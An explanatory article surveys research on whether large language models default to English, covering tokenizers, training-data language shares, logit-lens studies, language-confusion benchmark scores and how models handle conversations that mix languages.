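# Is English the default language of AI models, and do they revert to it when asked in other languages?

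## What does it mean for a model to have a default language?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. These models can converse in dozens of languages, but most of the text they learned from is in English. Many people conclude that English is their default, and that they fall back on it even when someone writes to them in Estonian or Hindi. "Falling back on English" could mean that the model answers in English, that it works through a problem in English before it answers, or that its internal calculations resemble English in some way. People often cite evidence for one of these claims to support another, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how a model works.

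### How a model produces text

Before a model processes a sentence, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are entries from a fixed list of common words, fragments of rarer words, and single characters. In Llama 2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, the list has 32,000 entries. The tokenizer breaks any character missing from the list into bytes, the basic units of computer storage (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Llama 2*). The list covers some languages better than others. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) reports that, among the simple words assembled for an experiment, 55% of the French ones had their own token, compared with 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian.

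The model turns each token into a vector, a long row of numbers (8,192 of them in the largest Llama 2), and passes it through a stack of layers, 80 in that model. Every layer adds a correction, which it computes from the token itself and the tokens before it. After the last layer, one more multiplication gives every entry $t$ in the token list a score $z_t$, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

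$$P(\text{next token} = t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

The software picks one token, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text and calculates the probabilities again for the next token. No setting in this loop fixes the language. A reply is in Korean because the software picked Korean tokens at every step, and it can switch to another language at any step. If an English word appears, the model predicts the next token from text that includes it.

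### Pretraining, post-training and the languages in the data

A model gets its probabilities from training. In pretraining, it predicts the next token in a large body of text, two trillion tokens in Llama 2's case. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct tokens more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text but makes a poor assistant because it may follow a question with more questions. Post-training then trains it to answer. For Llama 2, Meta first trained the model on sample prompts with good responses. People then compared pairs of answers, a second model learned to predict their preferences, and further training made Llama 2 more likely to produce answers that the second model scored highly.

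According to *Language, Language Models, and What We're Talking About* (2026), almost all the models that came to dominate the field were pretrained mainly on English, and developers usually add proficiency in another language later by fine-tuning on instructions in it. The paper lists a few exceptions that had substantial native data from the start, such as Minerva for Italian and GPT-NL for Dutch.

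Developers rarely publish the language mix of their pretraining text. *MEXA* (2024) cites Llama 2 as an exception. Touvron and colleagues ran an automatic language identifier over its corpus and found that 89.70% of the documents were English. Another 8.38% had no identifiable language, partly because some were computer code. German was next at 0.17%, and Chinese made up 0.13%. Meta warned that the model might not be suitable for languages other than English.

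Those small fractions still amount to a lot of text. As Wendler and colleagues point out, 0.17% of two trillion tokens is 3.4 billion tokens of German, and the Chinese share comes to 2.6 billion. The German text alone would fill more than ten thousand novels. These token counts are rough because the percentages count documents.

The model also does not have to learn everything from German text. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that models process equivalent questions in different languages through much the same internal circuits, and that features specific to one language act mainly in the final layers. MIT's *Like human brains, large language models reason about diverse data* describes a similar idea, which it calls a "semantic hub". If this is right, a model can learn how interest rates work from English pages and use that knowledge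 to answer a question in German. How far this shared processing is based on English is a separate question.

### Default, as opposed to best

A model's default language is the one it uses when the prompt doesn't determine which language to use, or when it fails to control which language it uses. These two cases need different kinds of tests.

An empty prompt gives a model no indication of which language to write in. In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, Takase and Honda (2026) had base models each write 100,000 texts from only the marker that opens a document, then identified each text's language. For comparison, they sampled Common Crawl, a huge public copy of the web.

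| Share of texts, % | English | Chinese | Japanese | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 43.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 92.3 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 74.9 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 73.4 | 22.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| LLM-jp-3 (Japan) | 63.4 | 0.1 | 36.4 | 0.0 |

Given an empty prompt, even a model from a Japanese project wrote in English nearly two-thirds of the time. Takase and Honda designed the exercise to estimate the mix of languages in undisclosed training data, and on Llama 2, where they could check, the ranking of languages matched Meta's published one fairly well. But they directly measured a default language, which in this setting is plainly English. The result says less about chatbots, because these were small base models and chatbot users never send an empty prompt. A question in Thai is itself a strong cue to answer in Thai.

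Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Neural FOXP2*, offer a definition that works for real prompts, provided they are neutral about language. Add up the probability that the model gives to all Hindi tokens at each of the first three steps of its answer, do the same for English, and subtract:

$$\Delta M = M_{\text{Hindi}} - M_{\text{English}}$$

A negative average over many neutral prompts means that the model favours English. The average was negative for Hindi, Spanish, French and German, and Saha and colleagues conclude that defaultness behaves like "a prior rather than a capability limit". The model can write Hindi, but it starts out favouring English. The Hindi result is probably the most reliable of the four, because tokens are easy to sort by language when the scripts differ. Sorting is much harder when languages share a script, since a token such as "an" belongs to English, French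 and German.

The other half of the definition concerns which language a model produces when it fails to use the one it should. Li, Xu and Xie (2025), in *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gave two models questions in Chinese, Arabic or Russian along with reference passages in a different language. When the models answered in the wrong language, they usually used English, even if neither the question nor the passages contained any. Many of the answers in the wrong language were correct in substance, so the models had evidently understood the question.

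A model may default to English and still perform better in another language, and the best language seems to vary with the task. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (Moskvina, Montero and colleagues, 2026) tested three popular models on short reading puzzles in 12 languages, and none of them did best in English. GPT-4o reached 94% accuracy in Spanish and 82% in English, while DeepSeek-V3 reached 93% in Italian and 75% in English. On tasks that involve searching very long documents, *One ruler to measure them all* (2025) ranked English sixth of 26 languages and Polish first. On other tests, models do much better in English. In *The Masked Advantage* (2026), every model did better in English than in any of 13 other languages on questions that did not depend on culture.

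A more capable model does not necessarily stay in the requested language more reliably. *LinguaMap* (2026) compared Bloom, an older multilingual model, with the much stronger Qwen-3-32B. Bloom kept to the requested language more than 70% of the time but scored under 12% on the tasks. Qwen solved most of its tasks but often switched to English while doing so.

### One prompt, three senses

Suppose someone asks a model, in Chinese, to translate the French word *fleur* into Chinese. The correct answer is 花 ("flower"), and the person expects it in a Chinese sentence.

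The *response language* is the language of the answer the user sees. A model that replies "The translation is 花" to a non-English prompt has reverted to English, even though the translation is correct.

Many current models write out their working, called the reasoning trace, before the final answer, and the two can be in different languages. The trace might begin "The user wants the Chinese word for fleur" and continue in English for several lines before the model answers in faultless Chinese. The model has then reverted to English in its *reasoning language* but not in its response language, and the person won't know this if the interface hides the trace.

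The *internal language* is harder to identify because the layers pass vectors to each other, not text. Researchers study it with a method called the logit lens. They take a vector from a middle layer, treat it as if it had come out of the last one, and see which token it would produce. Wendler and colleagues did this with a prompt similar to the *fleur* prompt, a short list of French words with their Chinese translations that broke off after *fleur*. Llama 2 produced the correct translation, 花, at the final layer. In the middle layers, the lens showed the English word "flower", even though the prompt contained no English.

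So a model can revert to English internally and still answer in the right language. Its written reasoning, or trace, can also be in a different language from the question. Takase and Honda used worked examples to get models to write out solutions in English, Chinese or Japanese to mathematics problems posed in eleven languages. The language can even change within a trace. Li and colleagues describe reasoning that starts in the language of the question and ends, with the answer, in English. An English trace therefore does not guarantee an English answer, and an English word such as "flower" in the middle layers does not show which language the reply will be in.

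### Errors and ordinary mixing

English words can be appropriate in a non-English answer. Bilingual speakers often switch between languages, sometimes within a sentence, which linguists call code-switching. People writing in Japanese normally write "AI" in Latin letters, so it is normal for a model answering in Japanese to do the same.

*Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term *language confusion* for output in a language that the user did not ask for and would not expect in context. Given an Arabic prompt, a model may answer entirely in English, write some lines in Arabic and others in English, or insert single foreign words into an Arabic sentence. These single words are the hardest errors to tell from code-switching. To avoid flagging normal usage, Marchisio and colleagues counted only English words that do not usually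 occur in text in the other language, and they left capitalised words out of their word list because many are names or acronyms.

*How Do Language Models Speak Languages?* uses a different term, "unintended code-switching", for the same kind of error. Language confusion includes more than reversion to English, since a Chinese word in the middle of an English sentence also counts. Someone who wants to show that English is the default has to show both that models switch languages by mistake and which language they switch to.

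### Where the presumption comes from

The idea of a default language rests first on training data. *All Languages Matter* (2023) puts the English share of GPT-3's pretraining text at 92.65%, close to the figure for Llama 2, and these two corpora are often cited as evidence. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) cites the GPT-3 share, adds that engineers designed tokenizers with English in mind, and concludes that English is the model's "default mode". That is a reasonable guess about a model from 2020, but it is inferred from pretraining data and tokenizer design, and post-training is meant to change a model's output.

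In 2023 Rait Piir made a bolder claim in ERR News, the English-language service of Estonia's public broadcaster, writing that the machine "thinks in English and translates the conversation at the last moment into Estonian". Wendler and colleagues quote the line as typical of what journalists and researchers assumed, and say nobody had yet tested it empirically. Moskvina and colleagues describe a similar proposal by Zhang and others, who argued that GPT-3.5 produces other languages by translating internally from English. Moskvina and colleagues object that the argument relied on data GPT-3.5 had itself generated.

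Wendler and colleagues gave the guarded answer that Llama 2 internally uses concepts that lean towards English. *Does Artificial Intelligence work in English?*, a two-sentence public summary from their university, EPFL, says that such models "seem to use English internally". The summary is not wrong, but a reader could easily mistake it for scientific confirmation of the Estonian remark.

Different observations would count against each version of the presumption. An English default in responses would be less plausible if models wrote in other languages about as often as in English when the prompt leaves the choice open, or if their wrong-language answers were spread across many languages. Reliable answers in the user's language would count against reversion, but not against an English default when the prompt leaves the language open. Several commercial models came close to answering reliably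 in the user's language in Marchisio and colleagues' tests.

A useful test of a model's default reasoning language is a prompt in a language such as Turkish, with no English instructions around it and no mention of how to think. Reasoning traces in Turkish would be evidence against an English default, as would traces in Chinese, though those would point to a different kind of default. English traces are not evidence either way if the model was asked to reason in English.

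The internal claim is the hardest to refute, partly because of the limits of the logit lens, which expresses every vector as tokens and leaves out any part that doesn't correspond to a token. Even a vector that represented meaning independent of any language would show up as some word, and English words may just be the nearest. The claim would be weaker if the correct Chinese word appeared in the middle layers as early as its English counterpart, or if no single language dominated those layers. It would also be weaker if models trained on little English still passed through English in those layers, because the usual explanation for this pattern is the training data.

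## Do models answer in English when asked in another language?

Large commercial models usually don't answer in English when asked in another widely spoken language. The leading commercial models of 2024 already answered in the language of the question about 99% of the time. Models use English more often when the instructions are in English, when the model is small, and when the language is low-resource, meaning that little text in it is available for training. Some popular free models used to answer in English far more often.

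### The Language Confusion Benchmark

The 99% figure comes from the Language Confusion Benchmark, which Marchisio and colleagues published in 2024 and several other groups have since reused. It covers 15 languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese.

The monolingual part has 2,600 prompts in these languages, with ordinary questions such as how to clean chopsticks (in Chinese) or how to calculate the Gini index (in German). Someone who asks in German is implicitly requesting an answer in German. The cross-lingual part has 4,500 English prompts with an instruction to answer in one of the other 14 languages, such as "Reply in Turkish" at the end. A company might do this if it writes one set of English instructions for customers in many countries.

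A program called fastText identifies the language of every line longer than four words. The line-level pass rate is the share of answers in which every line is in the expected language, so an otherwise Korean answer with one English line fails. Marchisio and colleagues chose this strict rule because even one slip can make an answer jarring or hard to understand.

The word-level pass rate is the share of answers with no stray words, among those that didn't already fail on a line. In Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Chinese, the test checks for English words. In languages that use the Latin alphabet, it checks only for characters from other scripts, so it misses an English word in a Spanish sentence.

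Let $R$ be the set of all answers, $E_L$ the answers with at least one wrong line, and $E_W$ the answers with at least one wrong word. The two rates, and a third that combines them, are:

$$\text{LPR} = \frac{|R \setminus E_L|}{|R|} \qquad \text{WPR} = \frac{|(R \setminus E_L) \setminus E_W|}{|R \setminus E_L|} \qquad \text{LCPR} = \frac{2 \times \text{LPR} \times \text{WPR}}{\text{LPR} + \text{WPR}}$$

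The language confusion pass rate (LCPR) combines the two rates using a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of its two inputs. In an example from Marchisio and colleagues, a model receives 100 Arabic prompts and answers one in Arabic and 99 in English. Its line-level pass rate is 1%. Its word-level pass rate is 100%, because that rate excludes the 99 English answers and the remaining answer contains no English words. An ordinary average would be 50.5%, which would make the model look mediocre when it is nearly useless to an Arabic speaker. The harmonic mean is 2 × 1 × 100 / 101, or about 2%.

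Some models have scored close to zero in some languages. Llama 2 passed the line-level test on 0.3% of the Arabic prompts. *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) lists a combined rate of 2.02% in Hindi for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small base model from Alibaba. The same model scored 94% in Russian and 45% in English. The low English score can't be a reversion to English. These rates count every kind of wrong language, and base models go wrong in many ways, so a low score in another language doesn't necessarily mean the model reverted to English.

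### Scores in 2024

The table gives average line-level pass rates for some of the models Marchisio and colleagues tested. All of them had been through post-training.

| Line-level pass rate, % | Monolingual prompts | Cross-lingual prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B (Meta) | 48.3 | 38.4 |
| Llama 3 70B (Meta) | 46.0 | 30.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | 99.0 | 81.4 |
| Mistral Large (Mistral) | 69.9 | 58.2 |
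| GPT-3.5 Turbo (OpenAI) | 99.1 | 89.8 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 98.9 | 92.4 |
| Command R+ Refresh (Cohere) | 99.3 | 95.4 |

The popular presumption that models revert to English held about half the time for Llama 2 and Llama 3. Llama 3 passed on 98% of the Spanish prompts but only 31% of the German ones, 8% of the Chinese and none of the 100 Korean ones. The models' averages are slightly inflated because English is one of the 15 languages. Without it, Llama 3's average falls to about 42%. Marchisio and colleagues attribute the low scores to a preference for answering in English.

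Meta had largely fixed the problem by the next version, Llama 3.1, which passed on every Korean prompt. Much of the difference comes from post-training, which the section on causes discusses. The OpenAI models tested didn't have the problem. Even GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of them, passed on 99.1% of the prompts. So in early 2024, some widely used models tended to answer Korean questions in English, while others available at the time rarely did.

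Mistral Large falls in between, and its results varied widely by language. Its pass rate was 100% on French prompts and 98% on Russian ones, but only 29% on Vietnamese and 19% on Hindi.

Marchisio and colleagues worked at Cohere, which makes the Command models, and a Command model came first in both columns, which is a reason for some caution about the ranking. The affiliation matters less for the main result, since the GPT models scored within a point of Cohere's on monolingual prompts.

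### When the instructions are in English

Every model in the table did worse on cross-lingual prompts, which are mostly in English but include a short instruction to answer in another language. The best models scored between 90% and 95% on these prompts.

The score depended heavily on the prompt. GPT-4o passed on more than 97% of the simpler requests but 82% of the complex ones. People wrote the complex prompts for the benchmark, and their median length was 159 words. One asks the model to pick out the statistical techniques mentioned in an English text, write five fill-in-the-blank questions and summarise the text in 100 words, all in Turkish. Length alone doesn't seem to explain the difficulty, because Marchisio and colleagues found no clear pattern when they sorted the prompts by length. The position of the language instruction mattered for some models. Cohere's older Command R passed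 about 85% of the time when the instruction stood by itself at the start or end of the prompt, and 69% of the time when it was part of a sentence, as in "Write an essay in Korean".

Sometimes the whole answer is in English. *Purdah and Patriarchy* (2025) gives an example from Aya 101, an older model built for multilingual use. The prompt asked for the hobbies and values of a married Hindu man with one child, and ended with an instruction to answer in Hindi. Aya wrote, in English, "Reading, writing, gardening" and repeated the list over and over.

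Most failures of the better models are probably much milder. A single line in the wrong language is enough to fail an answer, so GPT-4o's score of 92.4% doesn't mean that it answered in English the other 7.6% of the time. A Turkish summary of an English text could fail because it quotes a sentence from the original. In *Language Confusion Gate*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) decided against using the benchmark, partly because they found that some of its prompts call for natural mixing of languages and that its language detector is sometimes wrong.

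Errors by the language detector may explain the low scores for Indonesian. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on a later model of that name, gives cross-lingual scores for nine models, and six of them scored lowest in Indonesian. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, scored 79% in Indonesian and at least 84% in every other language. It would be odd for so many models from different companies to struggle with Indonesian in particular, but a detector can easily confuse Indonesian with Malay because the two are very similar.

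The cross-lingual scores in *Command A* are similar to those from 2024. Command R+ Refresh still led with 95.5%, followed by Command A and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, both at 93.0%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 91.8%, Llama 3.3 70B 91.3%, and both Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 90.6%. Mistral Large 2 was well behind at 75.9%. GPT-4o scored 88.9%, down from 92.4% in the earlier paper. Command R+ Refresh's score hardly changed between the two papers, so the drop may reflect a newer version of GPT-4o. Whatever the cause, a three-point gap between two models on this test means little.

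### What the pass rates leave out

Marchisio and colleagues removed prompts that a model could answer with a word or a phrase, because language detectors are unreliable on short text. But people often ask chatbots for short answers. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026), four Llama and Mistral models often replied in English when asked for brief answers to factual questions in other languages. The researchers had to write a separate prompt template for each language, telling the model to answer only in that language.

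The benchmark also leaves out requests for code, equations and web pages. Stray English is hard to score in code because programming languages are full of English words. When Zhang and colleagues gave models programming problems in Arabic and Hebrew, they counted only stray Chinese and Japanese characters, not stray English. Someone who asks in Arabic for a short program probably wants the code in its usual form and the explanation in Arabic, but neither test measures how often models respond this way.

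The benchmark also doesn't test long answers, because it stops every answer at 100 tokens, which is a paragraph or less. One prompt asks for a Korean essay of at least 500 words, but an essay that switched to English after the opening would still pass. The limit may also favour some models over others. Marchisio and colleagues point out that a token holds more text in some tokenizers than in others, and a model that writes less before the cut-off has fewer chances to slip into another language.

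A pass doesn't show that the answer is good. In *LinguaMap*, Bloom usually kept to the requested language but got most of the tasks wrong. *LinguaMap* scores the main language of the whole answer, which is more lenient than the line-level pass rate. In *When English Isn't the Best Teacher*, Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran the Language Confusion Benchmark on six small models, with four worked examples in each prompt. They found no consistent relationship between the results and the models' performance on seven other tasks, so a model's test scores in Hindi are a poor guide to whether it will answer in Hindi.

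These scores also don't distinguish between dialects. If an Egyptian writes in Egyptian Arabic and gets an answer in the formal standard language, the detector still counts it as Arabic. *Command A* includes a separate test in which models had to write in the Egyptian, Saudi, Syrian or Moroccan dialect, with higher scores for keeping closer to it. Command R+ Refresh, which led the cross-lingual ranking and had a 95% pass rate on its Arabic prompts, scored 6.1 on the dialect test when the prompts were in English, compared with 33.5 for the Command A model.

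Each prompt in the benchmark is a standalone message in one language, apart from the cross-lingual instruction, so conversations that switch languages need separate tests.

### How much English is too much?

Zhang and colleagues avoided the detector's mistakes by asking models to translate English sentences into languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, including Arabic, Korean, and two that are missing from the Language Confusion Benchmark, Hebrew and Thai. They kept only sentences for which a human translation contained no Latin letters, and counted a model's translation as an error if it contained any. They did the same for Chinese and Japanese characters.

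| Share of translations with stray characters, % | Latin letters | Chinese or Japanese characters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5 Chat (OpenAI) | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 (DeepSeek) | 1.06 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 1.21 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 5.07 | 2.27 |

These rates are low, given that a single Latin letter counts as an error and the model is translating from English. They are also more than a year old, and the companies have released stronger models since. Smaller models did worse, with Latin letters appearing in 8.4% of translations by Llama 3.1 8B and 12.1% of those by Qwen3-8B.

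Every model in the table, including the two from Chinese companies, put Latin letters into its translations more often than Chinese or Japanese characters, though the gap was small for GPT-5 Chat. This fits the idea that models fall back on English, but a translation test exaggerates the effect, because a stray word may be one that the model failed to translate.

For smaller models, the result depends almost entirely on how much English the test allows. *TLPO* (Choo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) ran the Language Confusion Benchmark on four small models that anyone can download, in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, and scored the answers in two ways. The lenient version ignored English words, because abbreviations, technical terms and headings are often in English anyway, and penalised only other foreign words (Llama 3.1 8B, for example, put some Ukrainian into a Korean answer). The strict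 version failed any answer containing any English.

On monolingual prompts, 96.1% of answers passed the lenient version and 83.5% passed the strict one. So English appeared in at least one answer in eight, but only in small amounts, since more than 99% of words were in the right language. Many of these answers would look normal to a Korean or Japanese reader.

The gap was much wider on cross-lingual prompts, where 93.7% of answers passed the lenient version and 43.9% passed the strict one. More than half of the answers contained some English, and on average about 22% of the words were in the wrong language, nearly all of them English. Abbreviations and technical terms can't account for that much English. Small models still revert to English on a large scale when the instructions are in English, and a test that treats English as neutral does not detect it.

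### Newer models and smaller languages

*BabelArena* (Kuang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading models in 23 languages. The models worked as agents, using software tools to carry out tasks in several steps, such as planning a trip or ordering food. Eight of the languages were low-resource: Belarusian, Eastern Panjabi, Kazakh, Khmer, Burmese, Lao, Tamil and Telugu. Another AI model then checked whether everything the user would see was in the user's language.

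All five models kept to the user's language less often, on average, in the low-resource languages than in the high-resource ones. Part of this gap exists because Kuang and colleagues included English in the high-resource group, and a model can't revert to English from English. The task translations were also slightly worse in the low-resource languages, averaging 3.91 out of 5 for quality, compared with 4.28 in the high-resource ones. Neither seems enough to explain a gap that appeared in all five models, but both make it hard to tell how large the real difference is.

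Kuang and colleagues marked each change of language in a sample of failed runs from two of their four sets of tasks, and 91.2% of the changes were to English. In one set, most of the changes occurred in the agent's replies to the user, while in the other they were mostly in the short remarks an agent writes just before using a tool, such as a note that it is about to check the calendar. Models also switched languages more often on tasks that required structured output, such as a filled-in form or a formatted plan.

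Agents may be more likely than chatbots to drift into English because their tasks expose them to more of it. Kuang and colleagues had to leave the names of tools and database fields, and some reference documents, in English because translating them would have broken the software or changed the task. So an agent answering a Tamil speaker has usually just read some English. That exposure can't be the whole explanation, though, because Li and colleagues saw models drift into English even when neither the question nor the reference passages contained any.

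The difficulty of the task may matter as well as the language. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested models that write out their reasoning on increasingly hard tasks. Some stayed in the right language throughout, even as they got more answers wrong. Others drifted out of it gradually as the tasks got harder, or switched abruptly at a certain difficulty. The paper's clearest examples concern the reasoning trace, not the final answer.

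### Voice assistants

There is less evidence on voice assistants. In *τ-Multilingual*, Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues (2026) ran 4,500 simulated customer-service calls in English, Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese, Hindi, Korean and Mandarin, using voice systems from OpenAI, Google and xAI. They scored whether the agent completed the task, how well it took turns with the caller, and how natural and accurate its speech was, but not whether it kept to the caller's language.

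Native speakers who reviewed the calls noticed some English. Agents said "user id" in Spanish calls and "toggle data" in Mandarin ones. In Korean calls they read out the names of software tools, such as "check_sim_status". These sound like labels from the agent's software. If so, they are a spoken version of the slips that Kuang and colleagues found around tool use. Ray and colleagues don't list switching to English for a whole reply among the recurring faults, but without a pass rate for spoken answers, we can't tell from these calls how rare that is.

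An automated check for natural phrasing failed 30% to 43% of what the agents said, depending on the system. These failures include every kind of awkward wording, and only some involve English. Using English is also not always a fault. One of the simulated Hindi callers speaks fast Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, so an agent that used a few English words with that caller would be matching the caller's speech.

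## What happens when a conversation contains more than one language?

When the languages in a conversation conflict, models usually respond in the language of the user's latest message, provided it isn't English. If a user switches from another language to English, some models switch too, while others continue in the earlier language, which is the opposite of reverting to English. Reference passages and stray sentences can also shift the response language towards or away from English, at least in small models.

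### When the user changes language

*Query-Following vs Context-Anchoring* (Kim, Li Chen and Sotnikova, 2026) tested how five leading models respond when a user changes language partway through a conversation. The study used 182 English conversations from MultiChallenge, a test of how well models remember what a user told them earlier. Each has 3 to 19 turns, counting both messages and replies. Kim and colleagues used Google Translate to make German, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic versions, and an AI model then corrected about 18% of the translated turns.

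The researchers created a language switch by changing only the language of the user's final message. In one conversation, the user asks in Spanish about sociological issues, sets a limit of four words per theory, and gets a list in Spanish. The user then asks about cultural values in English. The model must still follow the four-word limit, but it could reasonably answer in either language. Every model received the same prewritten history instead of generating the earlier replies itself.

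GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged whether each answer was mainly in the language of the final message. This test is more lenient than the line-level pass rate.

| Answers in the language of the final message, % | Switch from English to another language | Switch from another language to English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 98.6 | 95.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 98.3 | 73.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 96.1 | 7.7 |
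| DeepSeek V3.1 (DeepSeek) | 88.3 | 51.9 |
| Command R+ (Cohere) | 89.3 | 0.8 |

Only the first column could show reversion to English, and it was uncommon there. The lowest score for a single language was DeepSeek V3.1's 73.1% on switches into Chinese, which is surprising because DeepSeek is a Chinese company. Command R+ had the most trouble with switches into Arabic, at 80.8%.

The second column is harder to reconcile with the idea that models fall back on English. The user has just written in English, so a model with even a slight bias towards English should answer in it. GPT-5 nearly always did, but Claude Opus 4.5 did so only 7.7% of the time, and Command R+ almost never did.

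### Anchoring, or a preference against English?

Kim and colleagues call the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.5 and Command R+ "context-anchoring", meaning that the model sticks to the established language of the conversation. But neither model stayed in English when the user switched to Spanish, as consistent context-anchoring would require.

Adding the two columns together makes the pattern clearer. Let $F(A \to B)$ be the share of answers in language $B$ when the conversation was in $A$ and the final message is in $B$. For any pair of languages, take

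$$S = F(A \to B) + F(B \to A)$$

A model that always answers in the language of the final message scores 200%, and one that always keeps to the earlier language scores 0%. A score of 100% means that the order of the languages makes no difference. For example, a model that answers in Spanish 90% of the time, whichever language came last, would score 90% in one direction and 10% in the other, for a total of 100%. This interpretation assumes that every answer that wasn't in the final message's language was in the conversation's other language. Kim and colleagues don't report whether that was the case, but it seems likely, since the models almost never answered in a different language when the whole conversation was in one language.

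GPT-5 scores 194% and Gemini 3 Pro 172%, so both mostly follow the user. Claude Opus 4.5, at 104%, and Command R+, at 90%, seem to have answered in the non-English language whenever the conversation contained one, almost regardless of where it appeared.

Switches between two non-English languages fit this reading. GPT-5 followed at least 96% of them. Claude Opus 4.5 followed 81.3% of switches from Spanish to Arabic but 19.2% of those from Arabic to Spanish, and 64.3% from Chinese to German but 35.2% from German to Chinese. It therefore answered in Arabic about four times in five and in German about two times in three, whichever language came last. With only two pairs of languages, this could be a coincidence, but along with the English results, these figures suggest that the model favours some languages over others and that English ranks low.

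Kim and colleagues suggest that some developers trained their models to be consistent and to avoid giving in to the user too easily, while others put the user's immediate request first. Training for consistency doesn't explain why Claude Opus 4.5 switched from English so readily. Another possible explanation is overcorrection, in which a model trained not to answer Spanish speakers in English learns to reply in Spanish whenever the conversation contains any Spanish. That is a guess, and testing it would require access to the training data.

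Conversation length mattered for some models. Gemini 3 Pro returned to English 82.4% of the time in conversations of up to five turns and 60.9% of the time in those of eleven or more. DeepSeek V3.1 also returned to English less often in the longest conversations, while GPT-5's results hardly changed. So the earlier language has somewhat more influence in longer conversations, at least for Gemini.

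### An instruction that changed almost nothing

Kim and colleagues then tried to override the behaviour by instructing the model to always respond in the language of the user's most recent message. They put this in the system prompt, a set of instructions a developer places before the conversation. After switches to English, Claude Opus 4.5 went from 7.7% to 7.1%, Command R+ from 0.8% to 0.7%, and GPT-5 from 95.1% to 94.0%.

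This is surprising, because commercial models usually answer in Turkish or Korean when an English prompt asks them to. Kim and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is deeply embedded. But they tried only one wording of the rule, which left the model to work out which language to use. A direct instruction such as "Reply in English" might have worked better.

The language a model answered in had little to do with how well it understood. Kim and colleagues report that task accuracy was stable across the conditions, and Gemini 3 Pro's stayed between 70.1% and 71.4%. After the user switched to English, Claude Opus 4.5 mostly answered in the other language but still got 49.9% right, compared with 48.5% when the user didn't switch.

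GPT-5's accuracy fell from 58.7% in conversations held entirely in another language to 52.5% when the final message was in English, so calling it "stable" is a little generous. Its accuracy barely varied when Kim and colleagues repeated the Spanish-to-English test, so the drop may be real. If it is, the model that followed the user's language most faithfully also lost the most accuracy. DeepSeek V3.1 fell too, from 40.3% to 37.7%, but a difference that small could be noise.

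Whether staying in Spanish is a fault depends on the user. Someone who switches to English on purpose will find a Spanish answer irritating, but someone who pastes an English question into a Spanish chat may prefer one. Kim and colleagues didn't ask users about these conversations, but they cite earlier research in which bilingual users preferred chatbots that matched their choice of language over several turns, which favours GPT-5's approach. The results may not hold for newer models, since all five are at least a year old. The four languages all have plenty of training text, so a speaker of Lao or Kazakh might see more English.

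### When the reference material is in another language

Chatbots often search the web or a company's files before answering and add the passages they find to the prompt. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The passages are frequently in English even when the question isn't, so the prompt contains two languages even though the user wrote in only one.

Li and colleagues measured how often such passages cause a model to answer in a language other than that of the question. They translated three sets of 1,000 questions, and the passages needed to answer them, into English, Chinese, Arabic and Russian. The question, instructions and four worked examples were always in the same language as each other, and the prompt explicitly asked for an answer in that language. Only the language of the passages varied.

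On one dataset, HotpotQA, Llama 3 8B answered Chinese questions in Chinese 92.0% of the time when the accompanying passages were also in Chinese, and 68.4% of the time when they were in English. Passages in other foreign languages had a similar effect, so the drop isn't strong evidence that the model favors English in particular.

| Question | Passages | HotpotQA, % | MuSiQue, % | DuReader, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
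| Chinese | English | 68.4 | 63.9 | 84.2 |
| Chinese | Arabic | 77.7 | 76.5 | 90.1 |
| Chinese | Russian | 79.5 | 64.5 | 83.1 |
| Arabic | English | 85.4 | 90.0 | 88.2 |
| Arabic | Chinese | 88.4 | 89.2 | 87.0 |
| Arabic | Russian | 88.6 | 89.8 | 89.5 |
| Russian | English | 80.2 | 81.9 | 84.3 |
| Russian | Chinese | 85.1 | 90.2 | 85.8 |
| Russian | Arabic | 86.8 | 92.5 | 90.9 |

The table gives the share of Llama 3 8B's answers that were in the language of the question. Li and colleagues call English the strongest source of interference, and English passages produced the lowest score in six of the nine comparisons. On average, the model answered in the question's language 80.7% of the time with English passages and 85.3% with passages in another foreign language. The difference is about six points for Chinese and Russian questions and less than one for Arabic. English passages therefore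 lead to more answers in the wrong language than other foreign passages do, but much of the effect comes from having foreign passages of any kind.

The models sometimes answered in English when the prompt contained no English, and this is still the better evidence for an English default. On the MuSiQue questions, more than 90% of Llama 3 8B's answers in the wrong language were in English for some combinations of Russian with Chinese or Arabic.

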